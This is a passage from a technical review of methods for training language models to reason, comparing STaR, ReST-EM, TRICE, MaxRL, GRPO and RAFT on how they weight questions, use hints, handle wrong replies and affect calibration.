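Zelikman and colleagues got worse models when they sampled at higher temperatures, and relied instead on rationalization, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint. Singh and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and dropped rationalization because, in preliminary experiments, it led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They give no figures for this. Phan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and also saw some correct answers with bad reasoning, but performance still improved on most tasks.

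Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, compared the options within one algorithm, which they call filtered EM. It samples one rationale and answer per question, keeps the pair if the answer is correct, and takes a gradient step on what it has kept. Only the sampling scheme changes:

- Rejection sampling allows up to one or five attempts without a hint.
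- STaR makes one attempt without a hint and, if that fails, one with it.
- Prompt posterior sampling uses the hint for every question.

The experiments used two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, trained for five rounds on three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA). Hinted sampling alone gave the highest accuracy. STaR always kept more examples, so more training data can't explain this result. The experiments did not include a mathematics benchmark such as GSM8K or MATH.

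Despite its name, prompt posterior sampling does not sample from the posterior defined above. That posterior contains only rationales that end in the correct answer, weighted by how often the model would write them without the hint. A model that has seen the answer may write different ones. The filter would also have nothing to remove from true posterior samples, because they all end correctly. The success of hinted sampling is therefore evidence that its rationales make good training data, but not that a more accurate E-step is better.

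Model strength may explain the disagreement over temperature. STaR's GPT-J could solve very few GSM8K problems before training, so a large share of its correct answers at higher temperatures could have been lucky. PaLM 2 was much stronger, and Phan and colleagues suggest this may be why random sampling worked for them.

Even a strong model gets more lucky answers on questions it finds hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves, in a statistical model of mathematical reasoning, that each additional sample is more likely to be a false positive as the sampling budget grows. If many attempts have produced few correct answers, the model is probably weak on that question, and its next correct answer is more likely to be lucky. ReST-EM's 32 samples per problem therefore don't fully protect against bad reasoning.

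Phan and colleagues found correct answers with bad reasoning much less often on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, because a number is harder to guess than one of a few options. Unhinted sampling therefore suits mathematics better than multiple-choice questions. More generally, according to *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026), posterior rationales are on average at least as useful as unfiltered ones if a rationale's usefulness is not negatively correlated with its chance of leading to the correct answer. When most correct answers are guesses, that correlation is close to zero and the filter adds little.

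Hints may also be more informative on multiple-choice questions. One of Lee and colleagues' examples asks how a broken bone heals, and the correct option is cell division. Before training, the model went through all four options and chose adaptation. Afterwards, it explained that healing requires new bone cells, which cell division produces. Given the right option, a model can often produce the fact that supports it. In a word problem, the final number gives little information about the steps, so the model can more easily repeat its faulty working and change only the last line, as the guide did with Josh's house.

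Phan and colleagues filled TRICE's memory with hinted rationales on BIG-Bench Hard, but found that doing so on GSM8K slowed training and gave worse results. They also used different models for the two tasks, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 for BIG-Bench Hard and the base model for GSM8K. An instruction-tuned model may be better at following a request to justify a given answer. Lee and colleagues' models were also instruction-tuned.

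Hints can still help with mathematics. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model explain the correct answer and used the explanations as positive examples in reinforcement learning. On the hardest level of MATH, this worked better than training on expert-written solutions. They argue that a good example must be reasonably probable under the current model and make the correct answer more likely, and that these explanations do both better than the alternatives. ExPO is designed for problems the model rarely or never solves without help, so even an imperfect explanation can be better than no positive example. ReST-EM made 32 attempts at each problem and could leave out the problems it never solved.

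## Does the choice of description change what the model learns?

The choice changes how much each question counts in training. For a question with success rate $p$, the gradient of expected accuracy is $p$ times that of the marginal log-likelihood, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a hundredth of the influence it would have under the log-likelihood. Phan and colleagues, who developed TRICE, see this as a weakness of the policy-gradient description, because the model may "give up" on questions it can't yet solve.

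The criticism fits the equations in the *STaR* paper better than it fits STaR as Zelikman and colleagues ran it. They sampled one nearly greedy reply per question, so each question contributes one example or none, and rationalization supplies examples for some of the questions that would otherwise have none. Greedy decoding and failed hints, rather than the factor $p$, cause STaR to neglect hard questions.

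Guu, Pasupat and colleagues compared the two objectives before STaR, in *From Language to Programs* (2017). They trained a model to translate instructions into small programs, such as one that moves a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The training data included the correct final scene but not the program, so the program was hidden, like the rationale in STaR. Guu and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of the success rates over the training examples, while maximum marginal likelihood maximizes their product.

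Suppose one model has success rates of 0.9 and 0.01 on two questions, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. The first model has the higher expected accuracy, which depends on the sum of the rates (0.91 against 0.80), but the second has the higher likelihood, which depends on their product (0.15 against 0.009).

Neither objective helps with correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Guu and colleagues found that at least 1,600 programs per example, on average, produced the right scene, and almost all of them were based on misreadings of the instruction. Both objectives divide an example's weight among its successful programs in proportion to their current probability. If a misreading is 100 times as probable as the right program, it gets about 99% of the weight under either objective. Guu and colleagues proposed a different update, which gives all successful programs roughly equal weight. This update,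 combined with a more random search for programs, beat both standard methods on their task.

### From expected accuracy to the logarithm

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the number of samples per question can move training from one objective to the other. Suppose a program samples $M$ replies to a question, averages $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct ones, and skips the question if there are none. Whenever at least one reply is correct, this average is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla\log p$. The chance of at least one correct reply is $1-(1-p)^M$, so the expected update is

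$$\big(1-(1-p)^M\big)\,\nabla\log p.$$

With $M=1$, the update is $p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of expected accuracy. As $M$ grows, the factor multiplying $\nabla\log p$ approaches 1, so the update approaches the gradient of the log-likelihood.

GRPO, the widely used policy-gradient method, subtracts the average reward of a question's samples from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those samples' rewards. For a 0/1 reward the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with many samples the expected update is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht identify this as the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

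The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log p$ for an easy question and a hard one:

| | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.01$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample (expected accuracy) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Average over the correct ones among 32 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.1 | 30 |

ReST-EM starts from the logarithm, but its practical loss omits the rescaling for each question. With 32 samples per question, the easy question yields 28.8 correct solutions on average and the hard one 0.32, again a ratio of 90. The cap of 10 solutions per problem reduces this ratio to about 31. So although ReST-EM is derived from EM, its first fine-tuning step weights these two questions almost as GRPO does. The ratio matters less later in a long M-step, because a flexible model can fit the kept solutions to every question, however few there are.

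Singh and colleagues also measured ReST-EM's gains on MATH by difficulty. Success rates rose at every level, but they rose most on questions that the base model had answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. The weighting would help explain why questions below 25% gained less, but these questions also have the fewest correct solutions to learn from under any weighting.

### Tests of the logarithmic objective

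Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the weighting matters in practice. Their method, MaxRL, averages over the correct samples as above and also subtracts a baseline. They motivate it with the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ samples all fail. Expected accuracy corresponds to the first term alone. The later terms reward the model for solving a question at least once in many attempts, a measure known as pass@k.

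Experiments compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a policy gradient method for expected accuracy whose baseline for each sample is the average reward of the question's other samples. All three trained on fresh samples and used a baseline, so the main difference was the weighting.

The first language-like task was finding a path through a maze. A model of about 3 million parameters was trained for 9,000 steps on mazes drawn from a set of one million. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. The effect is surprisingly large, since MaxRL with 4 samples can at most triple a maze's weight relative to RLOO. Small early advantages may have compounded over the long training run.

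A 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-sample accuracy after about 10 passes, but their pass@k fell far below the original model's. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook both after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

The largest experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-sample accuracy on all four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to pick out correct replies, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO when drawing many samples.

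With 16 samples, MaxRL's factor would be about 1 for the easy question in the table, compared with 3 for GRPO, and about 0.14 for the hard one, compared with 0.1. The main difference is therefore that MaxRL gives the easy question less weight. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's emphasis on very easy questions contributes to its loss of pass@k, but they leave this for later work.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded rewards by taking the logarithm of the chance of exceeding each possible score. On mazes, the extended method learned even when the starting model succeeded only 0.01% of the time, whereas methods based on expected reward failed. Tajwar is also an author of this paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

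Davis and Recht had argued before these experiments that no rescaling of the success rate $p$ is best in general, and they saw no reason to prefer any to plain expected accuracy. With a single question, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ also maximizes $p$. The same is true with many questions if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them perfectly. They compare choosing a rescaling to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

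They do acknowledge that the rescaling can affect the course of training, which is what MaxRL's results concern. Real models rarely reach perfect accuracy on every training question, so what they learn first and what they lose during training affect the final model.

Davis and Recht also object that the logarithm is a true likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. This objection is weak for STaR's questions, because the many correct replies to a question all end in the same answer, and the likelihood of that answer is well defined once the rationale is treated as a hidden variable. The objection is stronger for ReST-EM's programming problems, where many different programs pass the tests.

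Some changes of weighting seem to matter little. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a simpler policy gradient than GRPO and removed questions whose replies were all correct or all wrong. Adding GRPO's division by the standard deviation then brought little further gain.

### What wrong answers contribute

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong replies, whereas MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO use baselines to learn from them. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct reply counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −0.5. Like TRICE's control variate, the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, provided the samples come from the current model.

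In the earlier example with one wrong rationale (probability 0.5) and two correct ones (0.3 and 0.2), filtering produces no update if the program samples the wrong one. With a baseline of 0.5, the same sample changes the three scores by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, which equals the true gradient. The baseline also reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, summed over the three scores, from 0.335 to 0.06.

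Wrong replies are more dangerous when a method trains for many steps on old samples, as STaR does. Training can keep lowering the log-probability of a wrong reply without limit, which can ruin the model. Le Roux and colleagues saw this happen on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. By the end of training with uncorrected negative examples, most of its replies no longer contained an answer in the required format.

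Filtering prevents this collapse, but when Le Roux and colleagues removed the wrong replies, training reached substantially lower accuracy than their own method, which gives wrong replies a capped weight. Much of their method's advantage came from questions that the other model solved rarely or never. Their method worked best when correct replies made up 10–20% of the effective training data, compared with 100% in STaR, and accuracy dropped markedly once the share passed 50%.

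Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller cost. They tested RAFT, a close relative of STaR that samples several replies per question, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the current model on them. Unlike STaR, it samples at random, uses no hints and does not return to the original model each round. A second version, RAFT++, adds importance weights and PPO's limits on each update. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

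| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient (rewards +1 and −1) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong answers. Plain RAFT, which is closer to STaR, trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points. On these models, most of that gap came from how RAFT handled old samples, not from leaving out wrong answers.

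Xiong and colleagues also found that wrong replies can harm training. The plain policy gradient improved most when they removed questions on which all the sampled replies were wrong. GRPO ignores these questions automatically because every reply's reward equals the group average. STaR's filter also discards them.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and ended slightly behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's replies are, had dropped quickly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong replies help mainly by keeping the model exploring. A looser limit on increases in probability kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM's pass@k was higher than the original model's for every number of samples they tested, so filtering need not reduce coverage, at least over a few rounds.

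A comparison on smaller models is less favorable to filtering. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight replies per problem. These are percent accuracies averaged over five English-language mathematics benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
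| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| GRPO, above-average replies only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Policy gradient, raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| Policy gradient, GRPO's scaled rewards | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.

Removing below-average replies from GRPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8.6 points, leaving it worse than before training. The other two models lost 1.6 and 0.3 points. The 0.3-point loss is too small to rely on, because one benchmark has only 40 problems and a single extra correct answer there raises the average by half a point. RAFT's collapse on the smallest model may also overstate the danger of filtering. As Carrino and colleagues describe it, RAFT keeps the best-scoring reply to every problem, even when all eight replies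 are wrong and STaR would discard them.

The version with raw rewards is closest to the policy gradient in the *STaR* paper, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. It uses fresh samples and no baseline, and it trails the version with GRPO's scaled rewards by 1.2 to 7.4 points. Even a faithful policy gradient can therefore perform poorly if its estimates are noisy.

### Calibration

*EpiCaR* argues that training only on correct reasoning should also make a model overconfident, because the model never trains on failures that could teach it when to doubt itself. The paper measures each model's confidence as the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Calibration error is the average gap between this confidence and actual accuracy.

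The results support the argument for only one of the six models. After STaR training on MATH, the calibration error of Qwen-3-4B rose from 0.093 to 0.273, while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.2%. Calibration error rose slightly for Qwen-3-1.7B, from 0.101 to 0.124, fell for Qwen-3-8B, from 0.196 to 0.179, and barely changed for the three Llama models. Even Qwen-3-4B got better at assigning more confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, although its overall confidence was too high or too low.

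As a remedy, *EpiCaR* keeps the wrong replies and trains the model to answer "no" when asked if they are correct. This reduced Qwen-3-4B's error to 0.137, with about the same accuracy as STaR, but raised Qwen-3-1.7B's error to 0.297.

### Zelikman's next method

Zelikman's follow-up to STaR, *Quiet-STaR* (2024), explicitly uses a policy gradient. It trains a model to reason while reading ordinary web text, without questions or an answer key. According to *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), the model writes a short hidden "thought" after each token, and a thought is useful if it improves the model's prediction of the tokens that follow.

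The training rule is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the gradient for a thought $z$ and the next token $x'$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\log P(x' \mid z) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

leaving out the preceding text for brevity. The baseline $b$ can be the log-probability of the same token without the thought. Quiet-STaR thus has a graded reward and a baseline, neither of which STaR has.

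It also combines the two descriptions of STaR. The thought is a hidden variable, as in TRICE, and the model learns to produce it by policy gradient. This rule raises the average of $\log P(x' \mid z)$ over thoughts, which is a lower bound on the marginal log-likelihood because the average of the logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

The episode summary for No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), a podcast interview with Zelikman, says that his research focused on reasoning and on scaling reinforcement learning, and that STaR rewards successful reasoning steps. The summary does not quote him on this and misspells his name, so it is weak evidence of his view. Its description of STaR is also imprecise, because the reward depends only on the final answer.
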